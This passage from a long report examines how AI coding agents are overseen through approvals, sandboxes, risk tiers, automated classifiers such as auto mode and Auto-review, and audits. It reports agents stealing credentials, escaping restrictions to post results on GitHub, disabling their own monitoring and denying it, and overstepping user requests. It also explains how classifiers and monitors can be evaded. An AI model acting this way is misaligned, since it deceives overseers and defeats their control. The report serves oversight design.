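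The best reply is that removing the approver may also remove the responsibility. With an approver, there is at least one identifiable person who could have said no. AIhub describes an accountability vacuum around autonomous systems, in which no single party controls every link in the chain, the system acts faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for decisions that humans make one after another. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Without an approver, the user can blame the model, the developer can blame the user's permissions, and the victim may get nothing from either. The Kiro outage led to a dispute of this kind, with Amazon blaming a misconfigured role rather than its agent.

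But an approver who can't realistically catch the harm is a poor solution to this. Someone who clicks through 200 prompts a day has accepted responsibility for 200 actions but has real control over very few of them. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a machine much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. IBM, in a statement quoted by The Next Web, calls keeping a human in the loop "liability laundering" and wants people to be accountable at every stage of an AI system's development instead.

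Brandwine's proposal can fail in the same way. If Eric starts 40 agents on Monday and one deletes a database on Thursday, the log will record whose agent it was, but Eric may have had no more control over the deletion than the tired approver would have. Holding Eric responsible is fair only if Eric could limit what the agents were able to do and had time to understand the risks before starting them. Even then, assigning responsibility afterwards can't prevent the deletion. Human approval is still worthwhile for actions that nobody can undo, provided that the approver understands the action, can refuse it, and faces such decisions rarely enough to think each one through.

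## Limiting what needs human review: permissions, reversible actions and risk tiers

People can think each approval through only if there are few of them. An organisation can reduce the number by limiting what an agent can do and making its mistakes easy to undo. Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 53% already restricted their agents' access and 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers begin overseeing an agent while they are still configuring it and planning the work.

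### One database migration, step by step

Suppose an online shop stores each customer's full name in one database column and wants separate columns for first and last names. A developer asks an agent to write and run the migration, which is the change to the database's structure. If the agent uses the developer's login, any of its commands could delete or leak customer records, and a reviewer would have to catch every harmful command.

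The shop therefore gives the agent its own account, which can see how the live database is organised but can't read or change the records. The agent then can't wipe those records with a careless command, even if nobody reads its prompts. This protection fails if the agent finds another login, as OpenAI's models did when they stole credentials in July 2026, so the shop also has to keep passwords out of the agent's reach. Someone should also check the account's permissions, but only once per account rather than for every command.

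Next, the shop runs the agent in a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default sandbox in Codex. The agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access and needs approval for anything more. The reviewer no longer has to stop the agent from deleting files elsewhere on the computer or sending data to an outside server. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. At 33 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' best-informed volunteers typically took, approving all 10,000 would take about 92 hours, and approving the 720 would take under seven.

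Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Impatient users also exempt commands from them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of the people using Codex within OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself without the restrictions. An agent can still damage whatever is inside the sandbox, so the shop should put only a copy of the project there.

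The agent then tries the migration on a separate test database of invented customers. If its script crashes or loses half the rows, no real customer is affected, and an automatic count of the rows before and after will reveal the loss. But the test only covers cases somebody thought of. If every invented customer has two names, a script that leaves the record blank for anyone with a single name will pass.

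Once the tests pass, a deployment system runs the migration on the live database, so the agent never needs access to it. The system first makes a backup and restores it on a spare machine to check that it works. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared along with his database, so the shop keeps this one in an account that neither the agent nor the deployment system can delete from. The shop no longer depends on a reviewer to prevent permanent loss of the existing records. However, the backup won't contain orders placed after it was made, and it can't undo a leak.

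The migration adds the new columns but leaves the old one in place. The website starts using the new columns for 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, so a fault that got past all the earlier checks initially affects one customer in a hundred. If errors rise above a set level, the system automatically switches everyone back to the old column. The website has to keep both the old and new columns up to date in the meantime, or switching back would lose recent changes. Automatic rollback responds only to what the system measures. If the script has swapped first and last names, the site will keep running normally, and the shop will probably learn of the mistake from customers.

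People still have to decide how to handle names that don't fit the pattern, and to approve deleting the old column, perhaps a month later. That deletion is the only step in the plan that would be hard to undo. These arrangements are too much work for a single migration, but the shop can reuse them for every later one.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

The developer could also approve a plan for the whole migration in advance. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, although, as discussed earlier, that doesn't prove they read plans more carefully. Many developers would prefer fewer, better-timed questions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two others wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. In Wu and colleagues' larger survey, 65% wanted agents to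 check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous.

Approving a plan is only useful if the agent follows it. Grigorev had told his agent to delete only the duplicates, and the loss came when it proposed a different method that he found reasonable. Software can do some of the checking by turning the approved plan into a temporary permission. For the migration, this might cover one script and one table, and the agent would have to stop and ask before touching anything else. Wu and colleagues found that among developers who had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted a check-in when the agent departed from its plan, compared with 34% of the others.

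The check has to compare effects as well as commands, since `terraform destroy` can delete two duplicate resources or all of a business's infrastructure. Terraform can save a list of everything it would create, change or delete, and later make exactly those changes. In Grigorev's case, the list would have included the course platform's database, but he would still have had to read it to notice.

Plans may also be a sign of better work. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,707 pull requests and found that agents that stated a plan were less likely to abandon their work after human feedback. But plans may be more common on easier tasks, and an agent can finish a task without doing it safely.

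### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Experienced users often let an agent run without approvals and interrupt it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the earlier figures on this habit, counts interruptions per turn, where a turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user interrupts. Anthropic sees the habit as active monitoring, but The Decoder stresses that interruptions rise only from 5% to about 9% of turns as users gain experience.

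Most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

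People can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of practitioners interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40% let them run with little active monitoring, so some people do both. Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) did not follow the agent's activity continuously, and often looked only for answers to specific questions. The research on sustained attention suggests that telling people to watch more closely would not help for long.

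The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes. This gives a user plenty of time to notice an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program. But a deletion can take less than a second, so even an attentive user may be too late to stop it.

Agents can also pause to ask for clarification. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

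### Sorting actions into tiers

A risk tier is a class of actions or changes that receive the same level of review. An organisation can sensibly assign tiers by reversibility, reach and uncertainty. Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. Reach is how many people or systems it could affect before anyone notices. Uncertainty is how little experience the organisation has with this agent doing this kind of work. The table applies these criteria to the shop.

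| Type of action | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, small reach, familiar | Running the migration on the test database | Automatic checks only |
| Reversible, but wide reach or unfamiliar | Moving all customers to the new columns | A person approves the plan; staged release and rollback |
| Irreversible | Deleting the old column | Someone who knows the data approves the action itself |

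With risk tiers, an organisation can apply the cost test for review to each class of action separately, rather than to an average that describes none of them well. Anthropic estimated in a study that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its public API, which lets other software use its models, appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, a person would approve four in a session of 500. But Claude classified each action individually, so the estimate would not include harm that builds up over several steps.

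### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has tested risk tiers on a large scale. According to Meta (2025), its Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a code change, or "diff", is to cause an incident in live systems. An early version used logistic regression, a statistical formula, to combine about a dozen facts, such as the size of the change, the author's experience and whether the same files had been involved in earlier incidents. The newer version is a language model trained on past changes labelled 1 if they caused an incident and 0 if not. The score for a new change is the probability the model assigns to the label 1.

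*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested both versions on past changes. The table shows the share of incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the highest-scoring changes.

| Changes held back | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 19% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 28% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 85% | 89% |

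Holding back 10% of changes at random would catch about 10% of incidents, so the language model did more than four times as well as chance. In the earlier example, where a review costs $75 and 0.2% of changes are harmful, reviewing every change would not be worth the cost even with a perfect reviewer. If the model's score worked equally well there, reviewing only the riskiest tenth would be worth the cost once the reviewer caught about 45% of the harmful changes in that tenth. But the 90% of changes that the model rated less risky still caused 58% of the incidents, so they need tests, staged release and rollback.

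Meta used the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday shopping season when it stopped most changes to avoid outages. It had already tried holding back only changes to the files that experts named as most critical. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that this method would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, not much better than chance. A regression model holding back the same number of changes would have caught 61%. This is discouraging for smaller organisations, which have too few incidents to train a model and would have to rely on experts' judgement.

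In the winter of 2023 Meta held back only 16% of changes, and engineers could still release some of those by giving a reason. Engineers released 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze and had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. There was no comparison group, and other improvements may have contributed. Meta also says that during a sensitive period in 2024 it released over 10,000 changes that it would previously have blocked, and that they had minimal impact.

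A score can predict risk without showing how to reduce it. In Meta's data, changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues think this is because engineers recognise risky changes and scrutinise them more, but still miss some problems.

### Fewer reviews for safe changes, more for risky ones

In 2026 Meta went further and let some changes go live without any human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. In a year, the average change had doubled in length and each developer was making 51% more changes, so the amount of code to review per developer had roughly tripled.

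RADAR's rules depend on where a change comes from. If a fixed program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, people approve the program once. Other changes come from AI agents following standard instructions, which Meta calls a runbook. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have rarely had to reverse them. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can make per day. By default, only the safest 20% of changes by risk score are eligible, but the limit rises to 50% for runbooks with a strong record. An automated reviewer then checks each change, and a delay before it goes live gives people time to reject it. They wouldn't have that time if an agent were acting directly on a live system.

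RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 live. Engineers reversed its changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and incidents were a fiftieth as common. Most of that gap could come from RADAR choosing easy changes. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the safest half of changes was about one-eighth as likely to cause an incident as the riskier half, with no difference in review. Adams and colleagues do not claim that RADAR caused the low rates. Still, experts examined all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", presumably meaning that a human reviewer would not have caught them.

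Meta tested adding a reviewer to the riskiest 5% of code changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 15,794 changes. Half followed the usual process. The other half got an extra recommended reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to release the change without resolving the risk. Authors could also clear the warning by adding a plan for safe rollback. In the second group, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes finished below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to release rose by only 0.45%. These results are promising, but the paper does not report whether the changes caused fewer incidents, and reviewers spent only 1% more time looking at them.

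### Cases that tiers handle badly

A one-line configuration change can stop a whole service, for example by reducing the number of customers allowed to check out at once to zero. Such a change may get a low risk score if the scoring treats larger changes as riskier. Meta says that configuration changes are another large source of incidents, and it has built separate models for them. Paraspatki and colleagues excluded configuration changes from their trial. An organisation without such models can assign these changes to risk tiers by how much of the service they could affect, regardless of their length, and apply each new value to a few servers first.

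Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together, as when the agent in Hossain and colleagues' example copied private invoice rows into a file and later asked to send it out. Classifying each action separately would miss this. One remedy is to let earlier actions raise the tier of later ones, so that an agent that has read private records needs approval to send anything out. Limits on totals also help. If deleting more than 100 records at once requires approval, an agent can still delete 10,000 without asking by deleting 50 at a time, 200 times. A daily limit on total deletions would prevent this.

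Teams may split a change to keep each part in a lower risk tier. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging agents' pull requests that add more than 500 lines, but an agent could avoid the flag by submitting two requests of 300 lines each. Smaller changes can be easier to review and reverse, but splitting shouldn't change the review that the combined work receives. Grouping changes by task and scoring them together would remove much of the incentive to split them to avoid review.

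Paraspatki and colleagues note that in Meta's trial, authors often reworked their flagged changes until the score fell below the threshold, which also spared them the extra reviewer. The researchers count this as reduced risk, and often it probably was. But some authors may have learned how to lower the score without making the change safer, and only a comparison of later incidents could show whether they did.

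### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be covered, but one that migrates an online shop's database normally would not.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop it safely. None of this requires a person to review every output, and plan approval, interruption or risk tiers could satisfy the article if they work in practice.

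The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Even this rule covers only matches that someone intends to act on, so people don't have to review every face the system scans.

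These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed above from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14 and its two-person check. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

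## Automated reviewers and what they miss

Even with tight permissions and good backups, an agent will need to take some risky actions, often more than a person can think through one by one. An automated reviewer can check them all without getting tired. In Anthropic's test, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. But automated reviewers also make mistakes, some of which are hard for anyone to notice.

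### How auto mode decides

Auto mode in Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can reverse them with version control. A classifier checks most other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. Auto mode ignores any standing rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because such a rule could let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

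Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier has to work out what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also has to decide whether the user authorised that effect, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side versions of the code, and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

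When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the program stops.

Without such limits, a persistent agent could keep trying until something got through. An early version of the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions in Anthropic's test on real cases. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 98% chance within 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version of a command will probably block a similar one. But the example shows why three blocks in a row is a sensible point to involve a person.

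In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. A careful user has an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant.

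### Apollo's attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, mainly by adding information about the environment it protects. For example, the classifier can now check whether code is going to a public or a private destination.

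Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This improvement is good evidence that Anthropic had not simply taught the classifier to recognise Apollo's examples.

Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate could be lower for that reason, or higher because an obvious attack can be easier to catch than a helpful agent going slightly too far. The 17% came from only 52 real actions in which an agent went too far, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since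 improved the classifier, so the current rate on real cases could be above or below 7%.

### Auto-review and the 10,000 actions

Codex's Auto-review checks a narrower set of actions. The agent works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat the sandbox's limits as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the proposed action should run.

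In OpenAI's illustrative sample, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

We can't tell how many of the seven refusals were correct. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, it refused 0.9% of them. At that rate it would refuse six or seven out of 720, so all seven may have been false alarms or actions that users would have wrongly approved.

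The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. If it does as well on real requests, it probably let through fewer than one harmful action, even if all seven actions it refused were harmful. That is a small risk for one developer, but at the same rate, the reviewer could approve up to about 750 harmful actions a day at a company whose agents take 10 million actions daily.

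The table compares the main test results. It doesn't show which company's reviewer is better, because each company used its own test cases.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after Apollo's first tests | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% |
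| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic attacks using hostile instructions | 0.7% |

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their own tests, they found cases where it could be misled into approving commands. It also never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, so it can't protect anything valuable the user has put there.

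A series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. A model was told to report its results only in Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions, then posted the results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A reviewer is more likely to notice this if it can check the whole session against the original instructions.

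### Automated review of code

AI models also review finished code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI was already using to review every pull request from its own staff. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious faults and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

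OpenAI chose to miss a few more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. In its formula, a comment is worth making when

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose a developer spends $20 of their time checking each comment, and a false alarm costs another $30 in lost trust. If fixing the fault would save $200, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 22% chance of being correct. Correcting a typo that would save $5 isn't worth a comment even if the reviewer is certain. But if the fault could cause $20,000 of damage, a 0.25% chance is enough. A reviewer tuned to avoid annoying developers may therefore stay silent about unlikely but disastrous faults, so a team may want a separate, more cautious reviewer for payment code or customer databases.

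The New Stack, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that every OpenAI engineer's pull request now goes through an AI security review that can block the merge without a person's involvement. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) summarises the report, in which Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, argues that people should now concentrate on discussing a change's purpose and design before anyone writes it. The company's code-review models reached "superhuman" scores on benchmarks, but those scores don't measure how often the review wrongly blocks a sound change to OpenAI's own code.

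Other companies are also automating code review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes internal projects where the median wait for a first review was often measured in hours. Cloudflare's AI reviewers now approve clean code and block merges over serious problems. Smith (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, reports that Anthropic has added automated security checks and suggested fixes to GitHub's pull request process.

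Research on public projects is less encouraging. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked at agents' pull requests that had comments but no formal review decision. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers should assist people, not replace them.

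The difference in merge rates is weak evidence for that conclusion. A reviewer that correctly found more faults could also lower the merge rate. Some pull requests may have had no human comments because nobody wanted the change. That would fit the study's finding that 20% of the pull requests with only automated comments were still open, compared with 10% of those with only human comments.

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how many of the automated comments were useful, by searching for words associated with serious problems such as crashes and security flaws. In 60% of the 98 pull requests that developers had closed without merging, fewer than about a third of the comments were useful by this measure. But they didn't do the same for merged pull requests, so they can't show that poor comments led developers to abandon the work. The word search may also miss useful comments that don't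 contain the chosen words. The results still suggest that many automated reviewers in public projects were noisy, which supports their advice to give these tools narrow jobs such as finding security flaws.

### When the agent and its reviewer share blind spots

An automated reviewer may miss the same things as the agent that wrote the code. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer were the same underlying model with different tasks. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of an agent's harmful changes. If half of the harmful changes come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches only 20% of those, its overall catch rate falls to 55%.

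OpenAI looked for signs of this. Developers changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of its comments on people's. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work. But when they limited the reviewer's computation in a test on known faults, its catch rate dropped faster for Codex's code than for people's.

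Neither test can rule out shared blind spots. If the writer and the reviewer both overlook a fault, the reviewer leaves no comment for a developer to act on. The known faults came from an earlier automated reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so the test probably left out faults that all these models miss.

Using another company's model as the reviewer might help, although models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes. Giving the reviewer different information may be better. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the 2025 post, an OpenAI researcher explains that the reviewer often doesn't know what the developer intended or have access to the full environment, so it has to guess. Developers can reduce this guessing by writing down what the change should and shouldn't do. Ordinary tests also help, unless the agent based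 them on the same misunderstanding as the code.

### Agents that hide what they are doing

An agent that deliberately conceals its aims is harder to catch than one that makes honest mistakes. Researchers call such concealment scheming, and OpenAI says Auto-review does not protect against it. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that one agent, told not to send Slack messages, applied this to automated security alerts too and removed their recipients. Another removed a connection to the monitoring system while adapting some code. No automated check stopped either task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*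 (2026) also reports that one of the agents later denied what it had done.

These cases show that a monitor is unreliable if the agent can switch it off, as the cybersecurity researcher Roman Yampolskiy said of them. They don't show that the agents were scheming. OpenAI has not established why the agents interfered with the monitoring, and is considering both an overly rigid reading of instructions and a tendency to evade oversight as possible causes.

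The obvious remedy is to run the monitor somewhere the agent can't change it. OpenAI already does this for Codex by monitoring the service that handles requests to the model. It has also revised Auto-review, which is mandatory for Codex inside the company, to block attempts to disable monitoring. But agents can start other programs that have no monitoring of their own. OpenAI plans to automatically stop programs that lack an approved monitoring plan, but has given no date.

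Companies can also combine monitors that look for different signs of trouble. Auto mode's classifier may block a harmful action even if the agent's written reasoning looks innocent. A monitor that reads the reasoning may notice a bad plan before any single action looks harmful. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the behaviour, an agent investigates it, and there is a further automated investigation before people respond. Such layers are useful if they fail in different ways, but a model that hides its intentions from one might also hide them from others.

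### Hostile instructions in documents

An agent may read a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions and mistake them for its user's, which is called prompt injection. The same text could mislead an automated reviewer that reads it.

Anthropic doesn't show auto mode's classifier the contents of files and web pages that the agent reads. A separate detector scans this material and warns the agent if something looks hostile. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector and persuade the agent to issue a command that still looks authorised to the classifier. Hiding this material also means the classifier can't always tell where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

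Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks turned off, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. OpenAI's Auto-review made a clearer difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

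Real attackers can choose new methods and keep trying, so even a perfect score on 72 scenarios doesn't prove safety. An agent that reads untrusted web pages should not also have access to secrets or permission to send data to any destination. Those limits still help when an attack gets past both the agent and the reviewer.

### False alarms and responsibility

Replacing approval prompts with an automated reviewer could just give people different tiresome messages. Suppose auto mode's classifier checks 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. With a 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's early tests, it would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Someone who checked every block would find that five out of six were false alarms, and might start to dismiss all blocks.

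Even so, the person would have a much easier job than someone approving every action. They would review 48 actions instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be harmful instead of one in 1,000. Research on rare targets suggests that people search more carefully when they find targets this often. Most blocks don't need human review anyway, because the agent can try another approach. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block.

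Automated review can also make it less clear who is responsible. If auto mode lets an agent delete a customer database, the user can say that the classifier allowed it, and Anthropic can point out that it never promised the classifier would catch everything.

An organisation can settle much of this before it turns the reviewer on. It can make one person responsible for the reviewer's rules and another for each agent's permissions, and record which version of the rules applied to each decision. These steps won't resolve a legal dispute with the supplier, but staff will know who has the authority to tighten a rule or shut an agent down.

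### What people still do

People decide what the automated reviewer should allow. Auto mode comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, and initially trusts only the code repository that the user is working in. An organisation can add trusted services, further prohibitions and exceptions, and can forbid some actions even when a user asks for them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar policy for network access, which allows expected destinations, blocks prohibited ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. These decisions depend on information that a general-purpose model may not have, such as which storage folder holds customers' medical records.

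People also settle disputed blocks. The person who decides should know the system involved and look at the action's effects, since the agent's explanation may be persuasive but wrong. They need time to investigate, because a hurried decision can undo a correct block, as when Anthropic's staff wrongly dismissed flags on faulty training environments.

High-stakes changes still need human review even when the automated reviewer finds nothing wrong, as Anthropic itself advises. If the automated reviewer checks routine actions, engineers have more time to check high-stakes ones, such as a plan to delete a live database.

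Finally, people have to audit the automated reviewer. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has testers try to evade them, and audits current internal traffic. The company that builds a monitor may overlook its own mistakes, so outside auditors are useful too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers monitoring of past activity, reviews of pull requests, sandboxes and classifiers that block actions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's outside assessment of the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report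 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews. Better access will matter more as models improve, because their limited abilities will be a weaker reason to think the risk is low.

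## Sampling, planted errors and rules for relaxing review

A team that lets an automated reviewer approve most of an agent's work needs to know how much harm gets past the reviewer. The team can estimate this by having people examine a random sample of the items that passed every other check. If auditors instead pick items that look suspicious, they learn little about the rest.

Suppose auditors examine 600 changes that have already gone live and find serious faults in three, or 0.5%. If they catch only 30% of serious faults, the true share is probably nearer 1.7%. At that rate, a team that releases 3,000 changes a month would release about 50 with serious faults.

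### How many items to check

A sample with no faults is reassuring only if it is large enough. If a share p of the items is faulty and an auditor's catch rate is d, each check has a p × d chance of finding a fault. The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the team therefore needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the number of checks, rounded up.

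| Share of items that are faulty | Catch rate 100% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 9,985 |

The amount of work depends on what is being reviewed. Hossain and colleagues' best-informed volunteers took 33 seconds per item, and at that pace reviewing 998 agent actions takes about nine hours. At the $75 per code review assumed earlier, reviewing 998 changes costs almost $75,000. The number of checks needed is roughly 3 / (p × d), so spending twice as long on each check saves time overall only if it more than doubles the catch rate, d.

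Sampling finished work cannot prevent a rare catastrophe, because the audit comes after the harm and will probably miss the action that caused it. If auditors check 5% of actions, they have a 95% chance of missing the one that destroyed the customer database. If such actions make up one in 100,000, auditors would need about 300,000 checks, all free of mistakes, to be 95% sure of seeing one. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) warns that its plans are unsuitable where faults number only a few per million. Audits are useful for learning about more common faults, such as whether routine changes still deserve light review. Irreversible actions need permission limits and approval beforehand.

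### Planted errors in airport X-rays

The formula requires a catch rate, which an audit can't measure because nobody knows what the auditors missed. A planted error is a known, harmless fault that someone puts among the real items to measure the catch rate.

Airports plant false threats using threat image projection, software that inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. At the Italian airport that Bassetti (2019) studied, screeners had 15 seconds to press a button when they spotted one, and then learned whether they were right. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

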